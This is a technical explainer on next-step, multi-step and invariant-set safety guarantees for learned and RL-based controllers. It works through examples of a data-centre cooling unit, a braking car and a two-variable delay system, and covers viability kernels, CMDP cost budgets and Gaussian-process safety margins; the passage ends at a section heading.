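# Next-step and multi-step safety guarantees for learned controllers

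## What does it mean for a learned controller to be safe at the next step?

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures a system and chooses an action for it after each measurement, such as a thermostat or the software that keeps a drone level. In a learned controller, the rule that picks the actions, or the model of the system behind that rule, comes at least partly from data. Many learned controllers are trained with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its rule to get more reward. A controller can get a high reward and still overheat a machine or crash a drone, so researchers in control theory and machine learning look for safety guarantees, which are claims, proved under listed assumptions, that the system will stay within certain limits. A next-step guarantee covers only the next measurement, while others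 cover a fixed number of steps or all future time.

Data-centre cooling is a convenient example, partly because people have tried to learn controllers for it. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) uses a simplified model of one cooling unit in a Google data centre. Every 30 seconds the controller sets a fan speed and a water flow. The cold air sent to the computers must not exceed a maximum temperature.

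Some vocabulary, with the cooling unit in mind. The *state* $x_t$ is the list of numbers that describe the system at step $t$ (five numbers in that model, of which one carries the limit). The *action* $u_t$ is whatever the controller sets. The *dynamics* are the rule that produces the next state,

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t),$$

where $w_t$ stands for everything the controller does not choose, such as a sudden burst of computing. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, also put the error of the learned model into $w_t$, which is a useful habit, since a wrong prediction and a real disturbance look much the same from inside the control loop. A *policy* $\pi$ is a complete rule for acting, $u_t = \pi(x_t)$. The *constraint set* $C$ contains every state that satisfies the limits at this moment: here, every state in which the air is cool enough.

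Limits on actions are easier to enforce than limits on states, because a program can be written never to output a fan speed above the maximum, while a controller influences states only through the dynamics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live experiments by Luo and colleagues on the cooling of two commercial buildings, where this difference appeared. The policy could respect its action limits by construction, but it had only predictions of future sensor readings, each with its own horizon.

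### One step, T steps, all time

An action is next-step safe if the state after it lies in the constraint set:

$$f(x_t, u_t, w_t) \in C.$$

Safety at the next step is a claim about one action in one state. It does not cover what the controller will do afterwards, or whether any later action could keep the system safe.

A guarantee over a horizon of $T$ steps requires that $x_{t+1}, \dots, x_{t+T}$ all lie in $C$. The later states depend on later actions, so the definition has to specify where those actions come from. Lu and colleagues fix the whole sequence $u_0, \dots, u_{T-1}$ in advance and call the sequence safe or unsafe. Their experiments use $T = 20$, which is ten minutes of cooling. Another option is to fix a policy and require that the system stay in $C$ for $T$ steps while that policy runs. A third is to claim only that a suitable policy exists. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement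 Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) calls a state "viable" if, from that state, at least one policy keeps the system within its limits for $T$ steps with high probability. This does not guarantee the safety of a controller that follows some other policy.

A safety guarantee must also specify when its horizon starts. In *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024), the window either moves forward with the clock or shrinks towards a fixed end time. A ten-minute moving window always covers the next ten minutes, whereas the guarantee from a shrinking window expires at the end time.

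Safety for all time requires $x_{t+k} \in C$ for every $k \geq 1$. Nobody can check infinitely many steps one by one, so proofs use sets. Schoellig and colleagues call a set $S$ *forward invariant* under a policy if every trajectory that starts in $S$ stays there. If $S$ also lies inside the constraint set, those trajectories always satisfy the constraints. The set is *control invariant* if, for every state in $S$, some allowed action keeps the next state in $S$. Forward invariance is a property of a particular policy, whereas control invariance only guarantees that a safe action exists now and that another will exist at the state it leads to.

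A next-step guarantee, renewed every 30 seconds, would amount to a guarantee for all time if the controller could find a next-step safe action at each renewal. The definition does not ensure this, and some states inside the constraint set have no such action.

The term "safe set" has two meanings in the literature. Schoellig and colleagues use it for the invariant set, as do *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), which calls the larger set the constraint set or allowable set. But in *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), the "set of safe operating states" is the set that the state constraints define, and Eisele and colleagues count every state outside the failure set as safe. They note in an appendix that the field uses these words inconsistently. Their example is a robot that has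 stumbled past the point of recovery but has not yet hit the ground. It is still in the constraint set, so they count it as safe, but Schoellig and colleagues would not. A theorem that a system "stays in the safe set" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which set is meant.

### In expectation, with a probability, or in the worst case

Since $w_t$ is unknown when the controller acts, the condition $f(x_t, u_t, w_t) \in C$ is still ambiguous: for which $w_t$ must it hold? An invented room makes the options concrete. The air is at 26.8 °C and the limit is 27 °C. The computers add 0.5 °C per step, and the controller can remove anything from 0 to 1 °C:

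$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.5 - u_t + w_t.$$

Safety *in expectation* requires only that the average next temperature be at most 27 °C. If $w_t$ averages zero, $u_t = 0.3$ is enough. This guarantee is weak because the average is then exactly at the limit, and if the noise is symmetric, the room overheats about half the time.

Safety *with a stated probability* requires $\Pr(x_{t+1} \in C) \geq 1 - \delta$ for some small $\delta$. If $w_t$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the controller needs a margin of about 0.23 °C for a 99% probability of safety ($\delta = 0.01$), so $u_t$ must be at least 0.53.

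*Worst-case* (or robust) safety requires the next state to be in $C$ for every $w_t$ in a bounded set $W$. If $W$ runs from −0.3 to +0.3 °C, the controller must remove at least 0.6 °C.

So the same room in the same state needs 0.3, 0.53 or 0.6 °C of cooling, depending on how safety is defined. More cooling uses more electricity, and this kind of trade-off is general. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) note in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that stricter formulations usually lower the reward. Lu and colleagues describe the high-probability guarantee as much stronger than safety in expectation, but say the weaker one might suffice when the transitions are nearly deterministic. That seems right, because the three amounts of cooling would be almost equal if the noise in the invented room were a thousandth of a degree.

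Over several steps, a probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each step separately, $\Pr(x_{t+k} \in C) \geq 1-\delta$ for each $k$, or to the whole run, $\Pr(x_{t+k} \in C \text{ for all } k \leq T) \geq 1-\delta$. The whole-run guarantee is stricter because small risks accumulate over the steps.

"In expectation" can also refer to two different things. Lu and colleagues take the expectation of the state itself, here a temperature. Much of the RL literature takes the expectation of a *cost*, and in one of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues list, the expected cost at each step must stay below a threshold. If the cost is 1 whenever the state is outside $C$ and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of a violation. A per-step limit of 0.01 on that cost therefore guarantees that the state is in $C$ with at least 99% probability at each step, which is much stronger than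 a limit on the average temperature.

A worst-case guarantee covers only the disturbances in $W$. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so no bounded $W$ can contain it. For this reason, Eisele and colleagues consider only finite horizons.

Results for learned dynamics also tend to combine all three strengths of guarantee. The one-step test of Lu and colleagues is worst-case over models, since an action must pass for every model within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the estimated one. For each model, the test takes an expectation over the noise. The true model lies within that distance only with probability $1-\alpha$. When a paper on learned control claims a robust guarantee, it helps to check what the guarantee is robust to and how confident the paper is that the set it covers contains the truth.

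### Limits on each state and limits on the total

So far every limit has applied to each state separately. A large part of safe RL uses something else, the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the next state depends, possibly by chance, on the present state and action alone. The constrained version, as Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, adds a cost $c$ for each step and a budget $d$ for the expected total:

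$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(x_t,u_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(x_t,u_t)\Big] \leq d.$$

(Many versions also discount later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 100 counts for only 0.37 of a violation at step 0.)

Engineers write temperature limits as constraints on expected total cost. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process with a maximum temperature. A step that takes the process above this temperature incurs a high cost, and the expected sum of these costs must stay below a threshold.

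A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still commit long violations. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25 per episode, an episode being one complete run of the task. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other 10, so its average cost is 10, well within budget. If the cost is the number of 30-second steps during which the data-centre air is too hot, the computers get hot air for 50 minutes in one run out of ten. A different policy could overheat the room for 25 steps, or twelve and a half minutes, in every run and still meet the budget. Both policies break the limit that the operator presumably cared about, which was that the air should never be too hot.

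A limit on total cost lets a low cost at one step offset an excess at another, which step-wise constraints rule out, as *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a *state-wise* constrained process by requiring every transition to satisfy $c(x_t, u_t, x_{t+1}) \leq w$, where $w$ is here a fixed threshold and not the disturbance. One of their examples is a robot hand holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A limit on the average over many glasses could still allow some to be dropped. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) similarly writes a data centre's temperature and power limits as conditions that must hold at all times.

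The distinction between a budget and a limit on each step matters, even though Wachi and colleagues prove that one can rewrite a budget as such a limit. In the rewritten version, the limit at each step is whatever remains of the budget. With a budget of 25, a cost of at most 1 per step and no discounting, this rules out nothing until the room has been too hot for 25 steps.

The size of the budget matters more than the form of the constraint. If $d = 0$ and costs are never negative, the expected total can be zero only if violations have probability zero, so the CMDP becomes a state-wise constraint. The probability of at least one violation in an episode is at most the expected number of violations. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality to connect the two families. A budget of 0.05 hot steps per episode therefore ensures that at least 95% of episodes have none, while a budget of 25 allows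 hot steps in every episode.

There are still good reasons to use totals. Some quantities, such as energy use or wear, accumulate, so a limit on their total is correct. Schoellig and colleagues point out that strictly satisfying constraints may be infeasible or overly cautious when disturbances are large. The cost also has the same mathematical form as the reward, so standard RL algorithms can include it as a weighted penalty. However, according to *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, when the policy is a neural network, training with such a penalty does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within its limit.

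### While learning and after learning

A guarantee also applies to a particular phase. During *exploration*, the controller tries actions in order to learn, and its policy keeps changing. During *execution*, a trained policy does the job it was trained for. Zhao and colleagues express the difference through the sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ that training produces. Safety after convergence requires only the final policy to respect the limits, whereas safety during training requires every policy in the sequence to do so. A controller that is guaranteed to be safe during execution may therefore have overheated the room many times during training, which is harmless in a simulator but not in a building. Lu and colleagues study exploration. Their controller has to vary the fans and the water flow to find out how the room responds, while keeping the air cool. Wachi and colleagues observe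 that algorithms that guarantee safety only after convergence usually limit a total, while those that guarantee it during training typically limit each step.

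## Why can a safe step lead to a state with no safe step?

Lu and colleagues describe a very small system in which a next-step safe action leads to a state with no such action. Their controller has an exact model of the dynamics and there is no noise, so neither learning errors nor chance causes the failure.

The state consists of two numbers, $y$ and $z$, and only $y$ has a limit, $y \leq 1$. The action comes down to a single number $u$, because its other component has no effect. The dynamics are

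$$y_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}y_t + z_t, \qquad z_{t+1} = u_t.$$

For example, $y$ could be the warmth of a room that loses half its warmth at each step, and $z$ could be heat the controller has already released into a pipe, which reaches the room one step later.

The system starts at $(1/2, 0)$ and the controller chooses $u_0 = 1$. The next state is $(1/4, 1)$, so $y$ is far below its limit and the action was next-step safe. But one step later

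$$y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + 1 = \tfrac{9}{8},$$

whatever the controller does in the meantime, since $u_1$ does not appear in this equation. (Lu and colleagues print the second component of that state as $1 + u_1$, where their matrices give $u_1$. The slip does not affect the argument, because $z$ has no limit.)

The system is stable, meaning that both numbers decay to zero if the controller does nothing. With $u_1 = 0$, $y$ falls from 9/8 to 9/16 at the following step. For the rest of their paper, Lu and colleagues assume that the controller knows a "nominal" safe action, which brings the system back within its limits if repeated. In a data centre, this action is to run the fans and water flow at very high rates. They note that after a one-step safe action, even the nominal action may not keep later states safe, and in the example its effect would arrive one step too late.

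The controller could have avoided the violation at step 0. Writing $y_2$ in terms of the starting state gives

$$y_2 = \tfrac{1}{4}y_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}z_0 + u_0 = \tfrac{1}{8} + u_0,$$

so any first action of at most 7/8 keeps $y_2$ within the limit. The next-step test cannot discover this. Since $y_1 = 1/4$ for every choice of $u_0$, the test accepts $u_0 = 100$ as readily as $u_0 = 0$.

In this system, checking two steps ahead is enough to keep every later step safe, as long as the controller can always choose an action of 1/2 or less. The state at step $t$ already determines $y_{t+1}$, so the action $u_t$ first affects $y_{t+2} = \frac{1}{2}y_{t+1} + u_t$. If $y_{t+1} \leq 1$, any action of at most 1/2 keeps $y_{t+2} \leq 1$, and the same reasoning then applies one step later. For example, the actions 7/8, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and so on hold $y$ at exactly 1 from step 2 onwards. A one-step check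 fails here only because actions take effect one step late, so checking one more step is enough to account for the delay.

### A car that cannot stop in time

Most physical systems are harder than this, because an action that takes effect immediately may still be too weak. For example, a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m ahead. The controller acts every 0.1 s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The state is the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$, and the limit is $d \geq 0$.

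In the next 0.1 s the car covers about 2 m, whether it brakes, coasts or accelerates. It will then be about 28 m from the wall, so every action passes the next-step test. But under full braking the car travels $20t - 2.5t^2$ metres in $t$ seconds, so it covers the 30 m to the wall in 2 s and hits it at 10 m/s.

A car moving at speed $v$ with braking $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop, which is 40 m here. If the car has been driving at a constant 20 m/s, then half a second ago it passed the last point at which it could stop in time, and the next-step test did not reject the step that took it past that point. At this speed, the test rejects full braking only when the wall is less than 1.975 m away.

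From 30 m, a 20-step plan of full braking contains no violation, because the car has only just reached the wall when the plan ends. The violation appears at step 21. If the car starts only slightly too close, the violation appears later. From 39.9 m, for example, full braking ends in a collision at 1 m/s after 3.8 s. A plan with no condition on its final state must therefore cover the whole stopping time, which is up to 4 s (40 steps) at this speed and would be 60 steps at 30 m/s. A plan that begins with an action other than full braking needs one more step. The lookahead needed for the car thus grows with its speed, whereas a fixed lookahead of two steps worked in every state of the two-variable system.

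Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of failure the "infeasibility phenomenon". They illustrate it with a car that follows another car and checks only that the gap will be positive at the next step. The car can drive much too fast and pass the check every time, until it reaches a state where it will collide at the next step whatever it does. They also find the phenomenon in simulated emergency braking when the plans are too short.

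### Working backwards from the constraint set

A single computation covers both examples. It starts from the constraint set, $S_0 = C$, and works backwards:

$$S_{k+1} = \{x \in C : \text{some allowed } u \text{ gives } f(x,u,w) \in S_k \text{ for every } w \in W\}.$$

$S_1$ contains the states that have a next-step safe action, in the worst-case sense. $S_2$ contains the states from which some action leads into $S_1$, where another safe action is available. In general, $S_k$ contains the states from which a controller can guarantee $k$ more steps within the limits, provided that it sees each new state before it acts again. The sets can only shrink or stay the same as $k$ grows, because $S_1$ is part of $S_0$ by definition and no new states can qualify when the target shrinks.

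In the two-variable system, $S_1$ consists of the states with $y \leq 1$ and $\frac{1}{2}y + z \leq 1$, which excludes $(1/4, 1)$. From any state in $S_1$, an action of at most 1/2 leads back into $S_1$, so $S_2 = S_1$ and later rounds leave the set unchanged.

The car travels the least distance under full braking, so a state belongs to $S_k$ if $k$ steps of full braking do not take the car past the wall. At 20 m/s this gives the following distances.

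| Steps guaranteed ($k$) | Time covered | Least distance to the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1.975 m |
| 10 | 1 s | 17.5 m |
| 20 | 2 s | 30 m |
| 30 | 3 s | 37.5 m |
| 40 or more | 4 s or more | 40 m |

After 40 steps the car has stopped, so further rounds of the recursion don't change the result at this speed. Over all speeds, the recursion converges to the set of states with $d \geq v^2/10$. This set is control invariant because a car in it can stay in it forever by braking fully. The margin $d - v^2/10$ can serve as a control barrier function for the car.

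It is also the largest control invariant set inside $C$, by a general argument. Let $V$ be any control invariant set inside $C$. Then $V$ lies in $S_0$, and every state in $V$ has an action that keeps the next state in $V$. If $V$ lies in $S_k$, that action also keeps the next state in $S_k$, so $V$ lies in $S_{k+1}$. The recursion therefore never removes any part of $V$. If $S_{k+1} = S_k$ at some round, then $S_k$ is itself control invariant and must be the largest such set. Many papers call this set the *viability kernel*. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) uses it to construct trajectories that a racing car can always continue.

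If the sets keep shrinking and no round is the last, the set of states that belong to every $S_k$ always contains the largest control invariant set, but it can contain other states as well. Suppose a machine must keep running, and its controller can load any whole number of litres of fuel at the start. The machine then burns one litre per step and cannot refuel. For every $k$, the controller can guarantee $k$ steps by loading enough fuel, so the starting state belongs to every $S_k$. But any amount of fuel eventually runs out, so the largest control invariant set is empty.

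Bertsekas (1972) proved in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* that the two sets are equal under a compactness condition. The condition holds if there are finitely many states and actions, and the recursion then also ends after finitely many rounds. It also holds for states and actions that are lists of real numbers, if the constraint set and the set of allowed actions are closed and bounded, the dynamics are continuous, and the disturbance is added to the next state. If the dynamics are also linear, the set of actions only has to be closed. The proof addresses the problem in the fuel example, where guaranteeing more steps requires a different first action each time. Compactness ensures that such a sequence of actions has a limit point, and this one action works for every $k$.

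The condition seems mild for most machines, since real fuel tanks and brakes have a maximum, but bounded actions alone are not sufficient. Bertsekas also constructs a one-variable system with bounded actions and a jump in its dynamics, and the limit fails there. Equipment that switches abruptly between modes may therefore need a closer look.

### When next-step safety can always be renewed

The recursion shows that a next-step check is enough exactly when $S_1 = S_0$. Under this condition, a controller that starts anywhere in $C$ and always takes a next-step safe action will never run out of such actions.

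If $S_1 = S_0$, every state in $C$ has a next-step safe action. Whichever one the controller takes, the next state is also in $C$ and so has a next-step safe action too, and this continues for ever. If $S_1$ is smaller than $S_0$, $C$ contains a starting state from which no action guarantees that the next state is in $C$. Bertsekas states essentially the same condition, that a controller can keep the system in a set for ever, from every starting state in the set, if and only if one round of the recursion leaves the set unchanged.

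The invented room from the previous section, with disturbances of at most 0.3 °C, passes this test. Even at the limit of 27 °C, full cooling brings the next temperature to at most 26.8 °C. Every state within the limit therefore has a next-step safe action, so $S_1 = S_0$ and the controller needs no lookahead.

Even when $S_1$ is smaller than $S_0$, a next-step check may work from some starting states. For example, if the controller of the two-variable system could never choose an action above 1/2, the system would stay within its limit forever from any start with $y \leq 1$ and $z \leq 1/2$, even though the constraint set would still contain states with no safe action.

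Some sequence of actions from a state may be safe for ever even though not every sequence of next-step safe actions is. The starting state of Lu and colleagues' example, $(1/2, 0)$, is in the largest control invariant set because a first action of 7/8 or less keeps the system in that set. But the action $u_0 = 1$, which is also next-step safe, leads out of it. Yang and colleagues make the same distinction. They call a state "endlessly feasible" under a given check if every choice that satisfies the check leads to a state where the controller can satisfy it again, however often this repeats. They prove that the largest endlessly feasible region, over all possible checks, contains exactly the states from which some policy respects the real limits for ever.

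This matters particularly for learned controllers. An RL policy uses reward to choose among the actions that pass the check, and the action with the highest reward may well lead to a state with no safe action, even if a more cautious policy would have stayed safe from the same starting state. Driving fast is a plausible example of such an action.

If the controller requires the next state to lie in the largest control invariant set, instead of merely in $C$, it can keep meeting that requirement at every later step while still looking only one step ahead. The difficulty is in finding that set. For the car at 20 m/s, the new check forbids coasting once the wall is less than 42 m away, because coasting would leave less than the 40 m needed to stop, whereas the old check forbids it only within 2 m.

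### Delay, limited force and disturbances

Delay alone is the easiest cause to handle. If an action takes $m$ extra steps to affect the limited variable, and is strong enough once it does, a check over $m + 1$ steps is sufficient in every state. Delay also makes other causes worse. If the car's brakes respond half a second late, the car needs another 10 m to stop from 20 m/s, and the plan needs another five steps.

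Inertia keeps an object's motion unchanged unless a force acts on it, but it produces long chains of doomed states only when that force is limited. A car with unlimited brakes could stop from 20 m/s within a single step, rolling 1 m if it slowed evenly. The recursion would then end after one round, as it does for the two-variable system. With brakes limited to 5 m/s², the doomed states at 20 m/s extend 40 m from the wall. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that a state can satisfy a geometric safety constraint, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle, even when no available action would prevent a later violation. One of their test systems is a "double integrator", in which the action sets the acceleration, as in the car. They compute its viability kernel over positions and velocities together, because position alone does not determine whether the system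 can still avoid an obstacle.

Disturbances can leave a system with no safe action even if it has neither delay nor inertia. Suppose the disturbance in the invented room can reach 0.6 °C instead of 0.3 °C. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, treat such cases as a game in which "Nature" picks the worst disturbance after the controller moves. Their recursion first shrinks the target by the largest disturbance, then finds the states from which the controller can reach the shrunken target. For the room, the target of 27 °C shrinks to 26.4 °C. Full cooling lowers the temperature by 0.5 °C per step, so it can reach 26.4 °C from at most 26.9 °C. The next round lowers this limit to 26.8 °C, and each further round lowers it by another 0.1 °C.

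The controller can guarantee 20 safe steps if the room starts at 25 °C or below, and any other fixed number of steps if it starts cold enough, but no starting temperature is low enough to guarantee safety for all time. The strongest cooling exceeds the heat from the computers by 0.5 °C. If the largest disturbance is below this margin, a next-step check is enough forever. If it is above, no controller can give a worst-case guarantee for all time. In other cases, a disturbance makes the control invariant set smaller without eliminating it. For example, if a wet road can reduce the car's braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20 m/s rises from 40 to 50 m and the stopping time from 4 to 5 s, but the car still has a control invariant set.

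A learned model that has seen only dry roads would classify the car at 45 m as inside the control invariant set, even though on a wet road it can no longer stop in time. Yang and colleagues add that the controller itself can be a cause, because a policy that is not yet fully trained may miss a safe action that exists.

### Viability theory and set invariance

The recursion predates safe RL by several decades. Control theorists arrived at it while studying how to keep an uncertain system within given bounds, and Bertsekas cites Hans Witsenhausen's work from 1966 and 1968 on finite-horizon versions of the problem. Bertsekas and Rhodes generalised the constraint set to a "target tube", a separate set of permitted states for each time step, with chemical processes and spacecraft re-entry as possible applications. Bertsekas then studied the infinite-horizon case in his 1972 paper.

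Viability theory, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in the 1970s, arrived at the same sets through different problems. In *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, Aubin and Cellina (1982) were concerned with systems such as economies and biological systems, which in their view do not optimise anything but must stay within certain constraints to remain "alive". They call a course of events *viable* if it satisfies the constraints throughout.

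Their central theorem concerns continuous time, where there is no next step. Under some regularity conditions, a viable course exists from every state in the constraint set if and only if, at every state, at least one available direction of motion does not point out of the set. Mitio Nagumo proved a version in 1942 for systems with no choice of action. The theorem's condition is the continuous counterpart of $S_1 = S_0$. For the car, the condition fails only at the wall, where $d = 0$ and the distance is still shrinking however hard the car brakes. It holds trivially at every state with $d > 0$, including the states from which the car can no longer stop. Checking the condition at the car's current state would therefore give no warning before impact.

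To use these results, a designer has to compute the sets at least approximately, and it matters whether the approximation is too large or too small. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out that the sets $S_k$ approximate the viability kernel from outside, whereas any control invariant set approximates it from inside. A controller that relies on $S_{20}$ for the car will accept 30 m at 20 m/s, which ends in a crash. If a control invariant set is too small, a controller that relies on it will only brake earlier than necessary.

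*Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* runs the recursion on a grid of states. Under certain technical assumptions, the result approximates the kernel from inside and converges to it as the grid becomes finer. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the car needs 10,000 grid points, and the five-variable model of the cooling unit needs 10 billion. Lu and colleagues object to an earlier method for computing a set of safe starting states because its computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Bertsekas avoids the grid for linear systems by computing control invariant ellipsoids, which exist if some linear feedback can stabilise the system and the limits on the actions are loose enough. An ellipsoid takes only a few numbers to store, but it usually leaves out some states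 from which the controller could keep the system safe.

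## How can the next step be checked when the dynamics are not known?

Both the recursion in the previous section and a plain next-step check need exact dynamics. A controller that learned its dynamics model from data can only estimate the next state, so its check has to include a margin for the model's error. The check accepts actions that break the limit if the margin is too small, and if it is too large, the check rejects harmless actions, including some that would have produced the data to reduce the error.

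### The worst model in a ball

Lu and colleagues assume linear dynamics with normally distributed noise $\xi_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + \xi_t.$$

The controller does not know the matrices $A$ and $B$. It estimates them by least squares, that is, it picks the matrices whose predictions have the smallest total squared error over the recorded steps. Lu and colleagues then bound the distance between the estimated and the true matrices, where distance means the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, this distance is below

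$$\varepsilon = \sigma_\xi \sqrt{\frac{d\,F^{-1}(1-\alpha/d)}{n\,\lambda_{\min}}}.$$

Here $\sigma_\xi$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $d$ is the number of state variables and $n$ is the number of recorded steps. $F^{-1}$ gives the quantiles of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each state and action variable. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes four times as much data. $\lambda_{\min}$ roughly measures how much the recorded states and actions vary in the direction where they vary least. If fan speed and water flow in a data centre always rose and fell together, no amount of such data could separate their effects. $\lambda_{\min}$ would then be close to zero and $\varepsilon$ would be very large.

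All models within $\varepsilon$ of the estimate form a ball, and an action passes the test only if it is safe under every model in the ball. One formula covers them all. For the variable that carries the limit, let $\theta$ be its row of the true matrices, $\hat\theta$ the estimated row, and $z$ the state and action joined into one vector. Then

$$\theta \cdot z = \hat\theta \cdot z + (\theta - \hat\theta)\cdot z \leq \hat\theta \cdot z + \varepsilon \lVert z \rVert,$$

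because the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The two sides are equal if $\theta - \hat\theta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points in the same direction as $z$. Such a model lies in the ball, so the right-hand side is exactly the worst next value: the prediction plus $\varepsilon$ times the length of $z$.

(The formula that Lu and colleagues print has a misplaced bracket, so that $\varepsilon$ multiplies the prediction as well. With a perfect model, where $\varepsilon = 0$, the printed version would give a worst value of zero for every action and reject nothing as long as the limit is positive.)

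Suppose the estimated model is $x' = 0.9x + 0.5u$, the state is 0.8, the proposed action is 0.4 and the limit is 1. The predicted next state is $0.72 + 0.20 = 0.92$, and $z = (0.8, 0.4)$ has length 0.894. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the worst next value is 0.965 and the action passes. If $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the worst value is 1.009 and the action fails. That value occurs when the true coefficients are 0.989 and 0.545 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. If the estimated model were exact, the controller could choose any action up to 0.56, but the test allows actions only up to about 0.47 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and about 0.38 when $\varepsilon = 0.10$.

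With noise of standard deviation 0.05, $\lambda_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula gives $\varepsilon = 0.10$ after 15 recorded steps and 0.05 after 60. The figure for 15 steps may be inaccurate because the derivation uses the distribution that the estimates approach as the data grow, and because in practice Lu and colleagues also replace $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\sigma_\xi$ with estimates.

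The check applies to the expected next state, so it ignores noise. In the example, the action that passes at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ has a margin of 0.035 under the worst model, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would push the state over the limit about 24% of the time. For 99% safety under every model in the ball, the check must require a margin of 2.33 standard deviations, which reduces the largest permitted action from 0.47 to about 0.24. The check also assumes that the real system is linear, since $\varepsilon$ measures only the error in the coefficients. Finally, passing the check does not guarantee that the step after next is safe, as the two-variable counterexample showed.

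A controller can use a finite list of candidate models instead of a ball. *LBA-CBF* (2026) scores each candidate on how well it predicted recent transitions, and requires an action to meet the safety condition under every candidate that is still plausible. It checks more than the best-scoring candidate because the model that best fits the past may not be the one that matters most for the current safety limit. The method also works for nonlinear models, but the true dynamics must be close to one of the candidates.

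### Margins that depend on the data

The margin $\varepsilon \lVert z \rVert$ grows with the size of the state and action, whether or not the controller has tried a similar state and action before. Lu and colleagues first derive an elliptical region of models, which is narrower in well-explored directions, and then loosen it to a ball. The ball simplifies the test but discards information about where the model is reliable.

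A Gaussian process keeps that information and does not require linear dynamics. It is a statistical model that returns two numbers for any state and action: a prediction $\mu(x,u)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x,u)$, which is small near recorded data and large far from them. A function called the kernel fixes in advance how similar the outputs should be for nearby inputs. The one-step check then becomes

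$$\mu(x,u) + \beta\,\sigma(x,u) \leq s,$$

where $s$ is the limit and $\beta$ sets the caution. Suppose two actions both have a predicted next value of 0.92, the limit is 1 and $\beta = 3$. If the controller has often tried the first action in similar states, $\sigma$ might be 0.01, and the upper bound of 0.95 passes. If it has rarely tried the second, $\sigma$ might be 0.03, and the upper bound of 1.01 fails. A few more observations nearby could make the second action acceptable.

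*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) describes two early uses of the idea. The SafeOpt algorithm used such bounds to evaluate untried decisions while optimising an unknown function. Akametalu and colleagues treated the unknown part of the dynamics as a disturbance and learned it with a Gaussian process so that their safety filter could be less cautious.

The required size of $\beta$ depends on how the controller chooses its actions. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) requires the prediction error to stay within $\beta\sigma$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ and, as printed, applies this to each state separately. That is enough for checking one action chosen in advance. A controller that searches many actions for a good one that passes the check is more likely to pick one for which the model is too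 optimistic. It therefore needs a bound that holds everywhere at once, which usually means a larger $\beta$.

Theoretical values of $\beta$ can be very cautious. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) drew the true dynamics of a test system from the same Gaussian process that served as its model, so the modelling assumptions were correct. With a target probability of 50%, the bound from the theoretical formula held 99.7% of the time on average. When $\beta$ was estimated from sampled functions instead, the rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the target. Many applications use a fixed $\beta$, and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) cites two earlier papers in support of this, although its own theoretical guarantee uses a $\beta$ that follows a schedule.

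Another option is to draw complete models from the Gaussian process and check the limits on each of them. These models resemble the bank of candidates, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how many are needed to make it very likely that at least one is close to the true dynamics everywhere. The paper acknowledges that this number can be large.

All these bounds assume that the kernel suits the real system. If the kernel describes smooth functions but a valve in the plant sticks and then jumps, $\sigma$ may be small where the prediction is wrong. They also cover only uncertainty about the dynamics, so noise needs its own margin. According to *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a common heuristic that treats the model error as bounded is reliable only for predictions one step ahead, because nobody has quantified how likely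 the true function is to lie within the assumed bound.

### Correcting an unsafe action

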